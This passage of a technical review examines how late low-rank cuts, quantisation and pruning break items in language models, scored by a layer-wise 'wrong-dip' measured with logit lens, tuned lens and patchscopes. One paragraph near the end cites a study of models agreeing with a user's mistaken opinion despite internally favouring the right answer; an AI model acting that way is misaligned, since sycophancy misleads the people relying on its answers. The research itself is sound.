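Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a target token and half the time by a fixed noise token. The model could work out the target from earlier in the sequence. When they removed the second MLP, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. In this small model, the MLP had learned to predict the noise token and attention had learned to look up the target. They found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B, a pretrained model. After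 the words "Madrid is located in", applying LASER lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300.

Whether an experiment detects this effect depends on how it scores answers. If the model may choose any next token, the cut changes its answer from "the" to "Spain", which counts as a gain. If the evaluator compares only "Spain" and "southern", "Spain" scores higher both times, by 3.4 to 1 before the cut and 6.8 to 1 after it. Deng's main experiments compare two candidate tokens, so they would hardly detect a cut that only suppressed common words.

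Still, LASER suggests that a late cut is not purely harmful. The cut may remove associations that compete with the right answer as well as ones that support it, which is another reason to count losses and gains separately. The depth pattern in GPT-J also suggests that a middle cut would do more harm than a late one of the same rank, as Deng found in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Rounding to the nearest step

Round-to-nearest, the simplest form of quantisation, divides the range of the weights into equal steps. In a common version with $b$ bits, the step size is

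$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}$$

and each weight becomes the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. At 4 bits the multiples run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.1, and weights of 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 become 0.3, −0.1 and 0.

The rounding error is about equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, so its typical (root-mean-square) size is $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$. Suppose that the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and that the largest of them is $4s$, which is about right for a row of ten thousand. The relative error is then

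$$\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{12}} = \frac{4}{(2^{\,b-1}-1)\sqrt{12}}$$

This comes to about 0.9% at 8 bits, 16% at 4 bits and 38% at 3 bits. These figures are approximate because real weights aren't exactly normally distributed.

The result depends on how many weights share a step size, because one unusually large weight enlarges the step for all of them. Per-channel quantisation uses one scale for each row of the matrix, while group-wise quantisation uses one for each short run of weights, commonly 128, which limits the harm from an outlier. Group-wise scales help even without outliers, because the largest of 128 normally distributed weights is only about $2.8s$. This lowers the estimated error to 12% at 4 bits and 27% at 3. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) notes that finer scales take up more storage, but one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per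 weight.

At 3 bits, Deng's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models kept only about half of the matched pairs right with per-channel scales, but 87 to 89% with groups of 128.

More elaborate methods choose rounded values that help preserve the layer's output. GPTQ rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding to reduce the error in those that multiply large inputs. *QAM-W* (2026) compared the error in the weights with the error in the outputs for the 96 MLP matrices of Mistral-7B. The output error was typically 0.57 times the weight error for GPTQ. For AWQ, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 5.53 across the matrices and was highest in the first layer. Two quantised copies with the same average weight error can therefore differ greatly in what their layers compute.

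Rounding the activations as well as the weights can do more damage than rounding the weights alone. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026), a study of retrieval models, reports that 8-bit activations disturbed the model about as much as 4-bit weights, and much more than 8-bit weights. Combining 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations did more damage than 4-bit weights alone. Deng describes the control only as whole-depth int8 (8-bit integers), so it is unclear whether it rounded the activations too.

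### Comparing the size of the two treatments

A low-rank approximation matches the weight error of quantisation only if the components it keeps hold enough of the matrix's energy. The required share is one minus the square of the relative quantisation error.

| Rounding | Relative weight error | Share of energy the kept components would need |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9% | 99.99% |
| 4 bits | 16% | 97.3% |
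| 3 bits | 38% | 85% |

A rank-64 cut would be as mild as 4-bit rounding in Qwen2.5-3B only if 64 of a matrix's 2,048 components held 97.3% of its energy. Real matrices are very unlikely to be that concentrated. When Thoma and colleagues kept 80% of the weights throughout Llama 3 8B, its largest MLP matrices (4,096 by 14,336) still had a rank of about 2,550, yet average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.8%. That is far more than the few points usually lost to 4-bit rounding. If 64 components had held nearly all the energy, the cut would have done no more harm than 4-bit rounding.

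A rank-64 cut therefore probably changes each matrix by tens of per cent, compared with under 1% for 8-bit rounding of the weights. Rounding affects all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, but if the errors added up like independent noise, their combined size would be only six times the error of one layer, or about 5% of a single layer's weights.

Larger changes to the weights don't always do more harm to the answers. Deng's late cut of Qwen2.5-7B must have changed the affected matrices enormously, yet it reduced accuracy far less than the middle cut of the same rank. The late cut therefore has a severe effect on the weights but a mild one on the output, whereas 8-bit rounding of the weights has a mild effect on both.

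### How errors pass through later layers

Damage to one layer changes what the later layers add to the residual stream, and those changes can enlarge the original error or offset it. Let $e_{\ell-1}$ be the error that layer $\ell$ inherits, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between what the layer adds in the compressed model and what it adds in the intact one. The new error satisfies

$$\|e_\ell\|^2 = \|e_{\ell-1}\|^2 + \|\delta_\ell\|^2 + 2\,e_{\ell-1}\cdot\delta_\ell$$

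Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the newly added error has length 2. If they are at right angles, the total error has length 3.6. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, the total is 4.0, and if it is −0.25, the total is 3.2. These small differences, repeated over dozens of layers, determine whether an early error grows quickly or slowly.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, measured the last term in Qwen3-32B. They rounded its weights to a 4-bit format and did the same to a copy with random weights. Rounding changed both sets of weights by nearly the same relative amount (roughly 9.5%, judging by the similarity they report), but the error after the final layer was 5.5 times as large in the random copy. In the trained model, new errors tended to oppose inherited ones. Over the first 48 of its 64 layers, this cancelled half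 of the squared error that the layers added, compared with almost none in the random copy.

They then tested whether this opposition was what kept the error small. In layers 17 to 48, they kept the length of each new error but changed its direction. Making it perpendicular to the inherited error nearly tripled the final relative error, and reversing it where it had opposed the inherited error multiplied the final error by 8.4.

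The rounding errors in a layer's own weights don't depend on the error that the layer inherits, so the opposition presumably comes from how trained layers respond to a disturbed input. If so, the intact layers after a middle cut should reduce part of the error it causes, and a late cut should leave fewer layers to do this. Judging by Deng's results at 7 billion parameters, any such reduction was far too small to make up for the damage from the middle cut.

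Thoma and colleagues found that adding up the damage from compressing each matrix separately underestimates the damage from compressing them all. This is compatible with the finding of Chen, Beyer and colleagues, which seems to point the other way, because they studied small errors from 4-bit rounding, whereas low-rank compression of a whole model can produce errors large enough to disrupt the computation in later layers. Neither paper tests where the boundary between these two regimes lies, and a rank-64 cut confined to a few layers could fall on either side.

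### Whether whole-model quantisation is neutral across depth

Deng uses whole-model quantisation as a control because it isn't applied at a particular depth. But quantising every layer to the same number of bits still produces larger errors in some layers than in others.

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantised two small models to 3 bits with GPTQ and measured the relative error in the output of every weight matrix. The ten worst matrices were in layers 18 to 30 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, and in layers 7 to 14 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The same procedure therefore caused its largest errors mostly in late layers of one model and in early-to-middle layers of the other. Deng also tested Qwen2.5-3B, but with 8-bit rounding, which is much milder than 3-bit GPTQ and may distribute its errors differently. Like Zhou and colleagues' measurements, Thomas's figures probably include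 error inherited from earlier layers as well as each layer's own.

The same change to the weights also did different amounts of damage on different inputs. When Thomas used English text to guide the rounding in Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 on English text and 4.37 on Arabic.

The layers with the largest errors were also not the best ones to repair. Thomas trained small corrections for the quantised models, either in all layers or in only some. In Llama, correcting the first half of the layers recovered about 10 percentage points more of the lost perplexity than correcting all layers. Correcting only layers 7 to 14, where the errors were largest, recovered 37%, against 45% for all layers. On exam questions, however, correcting the first half recovered 9.5% of the lost accuracy, while correcting all layers recovered 17%.

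The effect of quantising activations also varies with depth. *PhaseQuant* (2026) finds that the residual stream is more stable in the middle layers. Its method uses 8-bit activations in the layers it identifies as sensitive and 4-bit activations in the rest.

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed study of which inputs models handle worse after quantisation. They quantised four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits by several methods and ran them on 10,000 web documents. For each document they recorded the error, meaning the increase in the model's average negative log-probability per token after quantisation.

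Different methods tended to harm the same documents. The errors of two methods applied to the same model had an average correlation of 0.82, though only 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. Of the documents in the worst-affected tenth for at least one of the two methods, about half were in it for both, compared with one in twenty by chance.

Even in the intact model, these documents had unusually short residual-stream vectors in the late layers. Average correlations between vector length and 3-bit error ranged from −0.66 in Qwen2.5-7B to −0.80 in Llama3-70B. Chang and colleagues propose that the normalisation step before each MLP explains this. It rescales every vector and shrinks the few dimensions with extreme values. The short vectors have fewer such extremes, so after normalisation they are often the larger ones, and larger activations amplify the errors in the MLP's weights more.

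Chang and colleagues also decoded each intermediate layer as if it were the last. In Mistral-12B, the intact model's predictions for the worst-affected documents were poor until about layer 36 of 40 and then improved sharply, so these documents depended heavily on the late layers. Even so, restoring the last seven layers from 3 to 16 bits lowered perplexity on these documents only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the intact model.

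Chang and colleagues call this improvement marginal and blame errors that accumulate in the activations over earlier layers. The restoration covered 18% of the layers and removed about 17% of the damage, measured on the logarithmic scale they use to define error, so the late weights contributed roughly in proportion to their share of the layers.

Replacing activations lowered perplexity much more than replacing weights. Copying the intact model's MLP outputs into the upper half of the quantised Mistral-12B lowered perplexity to 6.05. Copying only the gate outputs brought it to 6.13, and copying attention outputs brought it to 7.61. In a 3-bit Llama3-8B, supplying the gates with clean inputs lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, but restoring the gates' own weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45. Accumulated errors do much of their harm at the gates, but the gates' own weights account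 for little of the error.

Deng argues that no measure tied to a particular depth should predict which items fail under low-bit quantisation, because the damage is spread across all depths. Chang and colleagues' results weaken this argument. They found damage that entered throughout the network but was still greatest on inputs that relied on late layers. The spread of the damage therefore isn't enough to explain Deng's observation that the wrong-dip failed to predict failures under quantisation. The results don't contradict the observation itself, since the two studies used different models, texts and measures, and a document that needs late layers to sharpen a prediction may have little in common with a matched pair on which the middle layers favour the wrong answer.

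### What a control has to match

Late low-rank compression and whole-model quantisation differ in both where and how they change the weights. If they cause failures on different items, either difference could be responsible. Two more compressed copies would help separate these explanations, one with mild low-rank compression in every layer and one with coarse rounding only in the late MLPs. If late rounding caused failures on the same items as late low-rank compression, location would be the better explanation. The kind of change would be the better explanation if the failures instead matched those from whole-model rounding.

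*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) applies part of this logic to a preference a model learned in training. It quantises only the transformer layers in one copy of the model and only the output layer in another. It also includes two controls that keep the size of the 4-bit rounding errors but change their pattern, one by reversing the sign of every error and the other by shuffling the errors within groups of 64 weights. An effect that appears under ordinary quantisation and both controls can't depend on the exact pattern of errors. A similar control for low-rank compression would drop randomly chosen components from the same matrices, with the same total energy as the components that truncation drops.

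The late and middle cuts should cover the same matrix types and the same number of layers, with ranks chosen so that both cuts change the model's output equally on a separate set of items. Total variation and the number of flips are reasonable measures of that change. Matching on both is safer because total variation exaggerated the effect of layer deletion in Khan and Tiwari's encoder.

The separate items should resemble the test items. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) uses a layer with two inputs and one output to prove that a better fit on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee a better fit on another. It compares two ways to round the layer's weights, and the one with the smaller error on the sample data is wrong by a full step on a new input, while the other is exactly right. Two treatments matched on general web text could similarly be unequal on short texts about negation.

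Sometimes no tested setting brings treatments to the same level of damage. Deng tried to match several treatments in this way in an experiment with freely written answers. Late cuts to ranks 512, 256 and 128 gradually lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B to 52%, 29% and 19%. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had already fallen to 4% at rank 512, and Deng concludes that it has no intermediate state to compare. But rank 512 is only 14% of the full rank of Qwen's MLP matrices, and any rank up to about 3,000 would still save space. Qwen's accuracy may decline gradually across the untested ranks between 512 and 3,000.

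## Finding items whose answer is corrected late in the network

If late layers correct a wrong preference on only some items, damage to those layers should break the corrected items first. Testing this late-rescue hypothesis requires a score for each item, computed from the intact model alone. Deng calculates this score, the wrong-dip, by following the model's preference between two answers from layer to layer.

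### The matched pairs

In each of Deng's 278 matched pairs (minimal pairs), the two texts share the same two candidate answers but differ in a way that changes which one is correct. In 200 pairs the texts give different values for something, in 48 one text negates what the other states, and in 30 they differ in what they permit. Averages over the whole set therefore mostly reflect value changes.

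An invented negation pair could look like this:

- Text A: "Mara did pass the test. Her result was a"
- Text B: "Mara did not pass the test. Her result was a"

The right next word is "pass" after text A and "fail" after text B.

### From layer scores to the wrong-dip

Normally only the last layer's vector reaches the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ to the vector $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer:

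$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This gives every word the score it would have if the network ended at layer $\ell$. For a text $c$, the layer margin is then

$$m_\ell(c) = z_\ell(\text{pass}) - z_\ell(\text{fail})$$

The order of the two words stays the same for both texts, so a model that answers both correctly ends with a positive margin for A and a negative one for B. Deng subtracts one from the other and calls the result a difference in differences (DiD):

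$$D_\ell = m_\ell(A) - m_\ell(B)$$

The subtraction removes any preference for "pass" that the two texts share. For instance, both contain the word "pass", which could raise that word's score whatever the sentence means. If "not" had no effect on the scores, the DiD would be about zero. A negative DiD is stranger, because it means adding "not" moved the scores towards "pass".

A positive DiD at the last layer doesn't guarantee two right answers. If the final margins were +5 for A and +1 for B, the DiD would be +4, but the model would answer "pass" both times.

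The wrong-dip is the deepest excursion of the DiD against the final decision between 25% and 90% of the network's depth. If $s$ is the sign of the DiD at the last layer $L$, this can be written as

$$\text{wrong-dip} = \max_{0.25\,\le\,\ell/L\,\le\,0.9}\left(-s\,D_\ell\right)$$

Commit depth is the point, as a share of total depth, from which the DiD keeps its final sign. The table gives an example for the pair about Mara, using an invented six-layer model.

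| Layer | Depth | Margin, text A | Margin, text B | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 100% | 3.1 | −1.9 | 5.0 |

The final DiD is positive, and both final answers are right. The window covers layers 2 to 5, where the lowest DiD is −0.9, so the wrong-dip is 0.9. The DiD is positive at layer 1 but stays positive only from layer 5 on, so the commit depth is 83%.

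The margin for text B still favours "pass" at layer 5 and switches to the right answer only at layer 6. The commit depth can therefore be earlier than the layer at which both answers are right.

### Where the logit lens misleads

The logit lens assumes a middle layer's vector is already in the format the output matrix requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this assumption as the method's main limitation and adds that the method's readings are correlational. The output matrix may decode a middle vector as "pass" even if that vector doesn't push the later layers towards "pass".

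The assumption fails badly in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the word the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased towards some words whatever the text. They measured this bias as the KL divergence between the average predictions of the lens and of the final layer, which was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared.

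Deng's subtraction removes lens errors that are the same for both texts. If the lens adds two points to "pass" at layer 12 for every text, for example, the two points cancel. But the subtraction doesn't remove errors in how the lens decodes the feature that distinguishes the two texts.

Something of this kind seems to happen in Llama-3-8B. Deng warns that the raw lens gives it a wrong-dip of 0.72, while a causal measure gives 0.023, about a thirtieth as much. The instruments can even disagree about which model has the larger dip. On a separate set of 142 items, Deng measured the untrained versions of two models (before the fine-tuning experiments) in both ways:

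| Model | Wrong-dip, logit lens | Wrong-dip, causal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.487 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.716 | 0.049 |

Llama's dip is about one and a half times as large as Qwen's when measured with the lens, but less than half as large when measured causally.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for the difference in format. It passes each layer's vector through a learned linear map before applying the logit lens:

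$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the prediction at layer $\ell$ as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final prediction, without changing the model's own weights. These predictions had much lower perplexity and far less bias towards particular words than the logit lens's.

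This objective can hide a wrong preference in the middle layers. For example, at layer 14 one part of the vector might favour "pass" while another only records that the sentence contained "not". If the training texts resemble the test pairs, the map can learn that the record of "not" predicts a final answer of "fail". It will then output "fail" at layer 14, although the model hasn't yet combined the two parts.

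Deng's tuned lenses gave different results depending on whether their training text came from the same domain as the test pairs. A lens trained on in-domain text can erase a real dip, so finding no dip with it is only weak evidence that none exists. A lens trained on other text is less likely to erase a dip, but it may translate the unusual sentences of a minimal pair badly. Neither lens is enough on its own to determine whether the middle layers really favour the wrong answer.

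Other depth results have held up better under the tuned lens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights), predictions of rare words settle later in the network than predictions of common ones. With tuned lenses, the gap kept its direction in all five models and was 0.73 to 1.25 times its original size. This finding concerns when a prediction settles, not whether it favours a wrong answer earlier in the network.

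A lens trained on a base model can also be used to read its fine-tuned versions, including instruction-tuned ones. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and found no significant loss on a set of conversations.

### Patchscopes: testing which answer a state produces

A causal test moves the vector and watches what the model does with it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general version of the procedure. In outline, applied to a matched pair, it works as follows:

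- run the model on text A and save the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$
- run the model on a neutral prompt that says nothing about Mara or the test
- overwrite the vector at one position of the neutral prompt with the saved one
- let the remaining layers finish and compare the scores for "pass" and "fail"
- do the same for text B, and subtract to get the DiD

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested a neutral prompt that lists words, each repeated after an arrow, to encourage the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents. In four models of 6 to 13 billion weights, this prompt recovered the model's final prediction better than the logit lens or the tuned lens from layer 10 on. None of the methods did well in earlier layers, which is a good reason to exclude the first quarter of the network from the wrong-dip.

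Deng applied a similar transplant to 17 models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The figure of 0.023 for Llama comes from this causal measure.

The transplant cuts the state off from its original text, but the layers after the insertion still run and, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, can add information of their own. The size of the causal dip therefore depends on how the late rescue happens. If a late MLP turns a lean towards "pass" into "fail" using only what is already in the vector, it may make the same correction in the neutral prompt, and the dip will then be small. If the correction instead requires a late attention head to attend to the word "not", it can't happen in the neutral prompt, and the dip will remain.

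A small causal dip could therefore mean either that Llama's middle layers don't favour the wrong answer or that its later layers correct the preference without attending to the text again. The second possibility complicates Deng's design because the low-rank cuts damage late MLPs, whose corrections the transplant could hide.

The model's own associations can also distort the reading. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the vector for "broccoli" from a text that described it as purple and inserted it into a question about whether the item was green or purple, and the model tended to answer "green". Across four models of 1 to 8 billion weights, such associations lowered the faithfulness of the answers by 18.84% on average.

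Their remedy subtracts the scores the model gives without the transplanted vector. Deng's DiD should have a similar effect, since both texts of a pair go through the same neutral prompt and a constant association cancels out. It wouldn't help if the association were strong enough to mask the inserted vector's effect completely.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the logit lens with the transplant on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, testing whether each step's internal state already supported the right answer. At middle depth, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. On all the others, the transplant detected support for the right answer and the logit lens did not. A lens error in that direction would enlarge a wrong-dip, as apparently happened with Llama.

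The same study found that a tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of classifications. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples. That is very few for a matrix with millions of entries, so the tuned lens may have learned little that would distinguish it from the logit lens.

### Which results rest on which measure

Deng uses the causal measure to compare model sizes and families, and advises others to do the same. In the matched comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, for example, the causal dips are 0.30 and 0.02 respectively.

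The predictions about individual items, such as the finding that a large wrong-dip goes with more flips under late low-rank compression, probably rest on the logit lens. Deng says the check a developer should run before compressing a model takes one forward pass per item, which is enough to apply the lens at every layer. A transplant needs a further run for each layer it tests.

Using the lens is less risky here than in a comparison of families, because inflating every item's dip by the same amount wouldn't change the order of the items. But the lens could inflate some kinds of item more than others. If it misread value changes more than negations, for example, a high dip would partly just identify the value-change pairs, which might be fragile for unrelated reasons. Correlating the lens dips with the causal dips across the 278 pairs, separately for each kind of pair, would show how serious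 this problem is.

### Late corrections outside the matched pairs

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) found independent evidence of late correction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to answer a question in one word while avoiding the most obvious answer, such as naming the capital of France without saying "Paris". Rana used the logit lens to track the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers on 2,500 prompts.

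When the model followed the instruction not to use a word, that word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. On prompts where the word was very likely without the ban, its final probability was 0.22 when the model followed the instruction and 0.86 when it didn't. Rana then copied states from runs without the ban into runs with it. In runs where the model had followed the instruction, copying states at layers 20 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by as much as 0.38, while copying them at early layers had no effect. The late states therefore carried the effect of the instruction, which a lens reading alone couldn't have established.

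The timing differs from Deng's account, however. The forbidden word had almost no probability before layer 22, so the middle layers did not favour it. Its probability also peaked at about 90% of the network's depth, at the edge of Deng's window. Rana's result supports correction in late layers, but not a wrong preference that forms in the middle layers and persists until the late layers.

Late layers can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed pictures with misleading descriptions, such as a red car described as blue, to models that accept both images and text. They tracked the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities, the same quantity as Deng's layer margin. When LLaVA-1.6-7B answered wrongly, its middle layers on average favoured the correct answer from the image, but its late layers reversed this.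 When image and text conflicted, the late shift was towards the text in 85% of failures and towards the image in 89% of successes.

Deng's formula measures distance from the final decision, so in those failures it would return a large value when the model had leaned towards the *right* answer. The name "wrong-dip" fits only items that the intact model answers correctly. Li and colleagues' results also fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that a late cut can correct answers.

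### Instruction tuning, model size and family

Deng compares the causal wrong-dip of instruction-tuned models of different sizes with that of their base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In Qwen2.5, instruction tuning adds almost nothing to the dip at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but it adds 0.140 at 3 billion and 0.182 at 32 billion. It lowers the dip in Llama-3-8B, and its effect in Mistral-7B lies between those in the other two families.

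The increase in the larger Qwen2.5 models is statistically solid, at up to 9.7 standard errors from zero. Llama's decrease is only 2.31 standard errors from zero, which is modest evidence when one paper compares so many models. Qwen3-8B also shows a decrease, but Deng reports that it isn't significant.

Deng describes the effect as emerging at 3 billion parameters. It grows much more between 1.5 and 3 billion than over the following tenfold increase in size. But with only one released model at each size, nobody can tell whether the cause is size or some detail of how the developers trained a particular model.

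The wrong-dip takes the most extreme value in its window, so random variation between layers pushes it up, and more so in models with more layers. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers at 1.5 billion parameters and 36 at 3 billion, which puts about 19 and 24 layers in the window. This effect distorts direct comparisons of dips between model sizes, but it mostly cancels out in comparisons between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version, because both have the same number of layers.

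The choice of instrument also affects the results for small models. On the separate set of 142 items, Qwen2.5-1.5B's dip, measured with the logit lens, is 0.487 before instruction tuning and 0.558 after. A researcher using only the lens would probably have reported that tuning increases the dip at this size too.

Differences between model families depend on the task. Deng also tested role binding, in which the model must track who has which role. The causal dips were 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.29 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 on negation. Llama's dip on role binding is larger than the other model's on negation, so the near-zero figure from the main test set doesn't describe Llama in general.

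Other work finds late reversals mainly in smaller models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Measured with the logit lens, support for the correct answer peaked at 73% of depth in Gemma-2-2B and 94% in Mistral-7B before it weakened, while in Llama-3.1-70B it rose all the way to the output. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four smaller Pythia models likewise overshot towards the right answer and then fell back, while the two largest did not. In both studies the models favour the right answer first, so the findings don't contradict Deng's results, but they are another reason not to assume that late changes of answer grow with model size. The Gemma, Mistral and Llama models differ in family as well as size, so size may not explain the differences between them.

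All of Deng's figures come from a single-author preprint of July 2026. Deng promises to release the code, the test pairs and the results but gives no link, so other researchers can't yet check the scores of individual items. Deng repeated only the 7-billion-parameter training experiment with several random seeds.

Deng's apparent threshold falls within the range of small models. The paper gives evidence that instruction tuning makes models depend more on late correction at 3 billion parameters, but not at 0.5 or 1.5 billion. The untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B has a causal value of 0.129, so the dip still occurs below the threshold. Deng compares compression treatments on one model from each side of the threshold. If the wrong-dip predicts failures in both, the increase from instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

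## Which items fail under each kind of compression

Items with large wrong-dips flip more often under late low-rank compression in both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Deng tested the base version of the 3B model, so the effect doesn't depend on the extra dip that instruction tuning adds at that size.

### Late cuts, middle cuts and 8-bit quantisation

Deng measured each item's wrong-dip before compressing the model, because damage to the weights could change the dip. After compression, Deng compared the original dips of the items that flipped with those of the items that survived.

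The p value for each comparison in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the dip were unrelated to flipping. The figures in brackets show how many times more likely items with large dips were to flip than items with small dips.

| Qwen2.5 model | Late MLPs, rank 128 | Late MLPs, rank 64 | Middle MLPs | Whole model, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, base | 0.0016 (3.7) | 0.0038 (3.0) | 0.14 | 0.78 |
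| 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.081 | 0.031 (3.0) | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 3B, base | – | 0.035 (7) | 0.20 | – |

Deng gives only two p values for 8-bit quantisation, apparently for the two 0.5-billion-parameter models in the order shown.

The pattern matches the late-rescue hypothesis. Damage to the late MLPs mostly breaks the items that seem to need a late correction, while the other treatments don't clearly affect these items more than others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the items that flipped under the late cut had a typical dip of 0.85, compared with 0.56 for those that didn't flip.

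Each comparison is fairly weak evidence on its own. Only the two late cuts of the 0.5-billion-parameter base model have p values below 0.01, and cuts of one model to rank 128 and rank 64 probably break many of the same items. The largest ratio, 7, has a higher p value than the ratio of 3.7, which suggests that few items flipped at 3 billion parameters. Seven flips among the high-dip items and one among the low-dip items would be enough to produce a ratio of 7. Deng doesn't report flip counts for these comparisons or layer ranges for the cuts.

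The p values for the middle cuts are low enough that a weaker link between dip and flipping is still possible, and Deng doesn't test whether the late and middle results differ. The 8-bit results may rest on very few flips. When Deng reloaded the uncompressed model, its answers changed on one to three of the 278 items.

### Larger models and other ways of removing structure

Deng repeated the late cut on Qwen2.5-7B and tried two treatments that delete parts of the network. Block removal took out 12.5% of the layers, which is four of the 32 in Llama-3-8B and three or four of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The residual stream passed through the gap unchanged. Channel pruning removed the half of the MLP's hidden channels that scored lowest on a magnitude-based measure of importance. These treatments and low-rank compression count as structural damage because they remove whole components of the computation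 instead of storing every weight less precisely.

A dash in the table marks a figure that Deng doesn't report.

| Treatment | Model | Dip of flipped items | Dip of surviving items | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late low-rank cut | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.99 | 0.48 | – |
| Late low-rank cut | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.24 | 0.62 | – |
| Late blocks removed | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 0.43 | 0.0003 |
| Late blocks removed | Llama-3-8B | 1.94 | 0.62 | 0.003 |
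| Middle channels pruned | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.011 |
| Middle channels pruned | Llama-3-8B | – | – | 0.042 |

Under the late treatments, the dip was two to three times as large for flipped items as for surviving ones. The link between dip size and flipping therefore extends beyond low-rank compression and beyond the Qwen family. Llama's values are far above its causal dip, so they must come from the logit lens, which exaggerates Llama's dips but still seems to rank its items usefully.

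After the late low-rank cut, models in both families still answered at least 94% of the items correctly, so no model failed more than about 16 of the 278. Llama failed too few items to test the hypothesis.

The pruning results are harder to reconcile with the idea that damage to late layers plays a special role. Deng pruned channels in the middle layers, and the high-dip items were again the ones that tended to fail. There are no results for late pruning. Deng also mentions removing middle blocks, but gives results only for removing late ones.

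Rounding to 3 bits produced a very different list of failures. With one scale per channel, the two Qwen2.5-7B models still answered about 45% of the items correctly, and the two Llama-3-8B models 55% to 59%. In all four, the correlation between an item's dip and its failure was about zero. Rounding to 3 bits is a better test of quantisation than rounding to 8 bits because it caused many failures, although models this badly damaged may be partly guessing.

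### Turning down the late layers

An experimenter can also weaken the late layers without changing any weights. Deng multiplied what each of the last 15% of blocks adds to the residual stream by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \alpha\,(\text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the model is intact. Deng also tried 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

Completely silencing these blocks lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the main set only from 98% to 95%. But it flipped 11.0% of the items in the top third by dip and none of those in the bottom third. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 0%. The contrast was largest on role binding, where silencing flipped 29.3% of the top third and 3.4% of the bottom third in Qwen2.5-7B.

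These percentages represent small numbers of items. The role-binding figures are consistent with 17 flips among 58 high-dip items and 2 among 58 low-dip items, and the 11.0% on the main set is consistent with 10 flips among 91 items. Ten flips against none is still unlikely to occur by chance (p ≈ 0.0015 on an exact test).

Deng treats attenuation as causal confirmation of late rescue. Attenuation does show that the late blocks' contributions keep some high-dip items correct. But at $\alpha = 0$ it is the same operation as block removal, because the blocks add nothing to the stream in either case. Deng doesn't specify which $\alpha$ the flip rates come from. If they come from $\alpha = 0$, the two experiments differ mainly in the share of layers they cover (15% and 12.5%), and they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

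Deng doesn't report attenuating the middle blocks, so the experiment can't show that high-dip items depend on late blocks more than on any other part of the network.

### Role binding and the weaker contrast in depth

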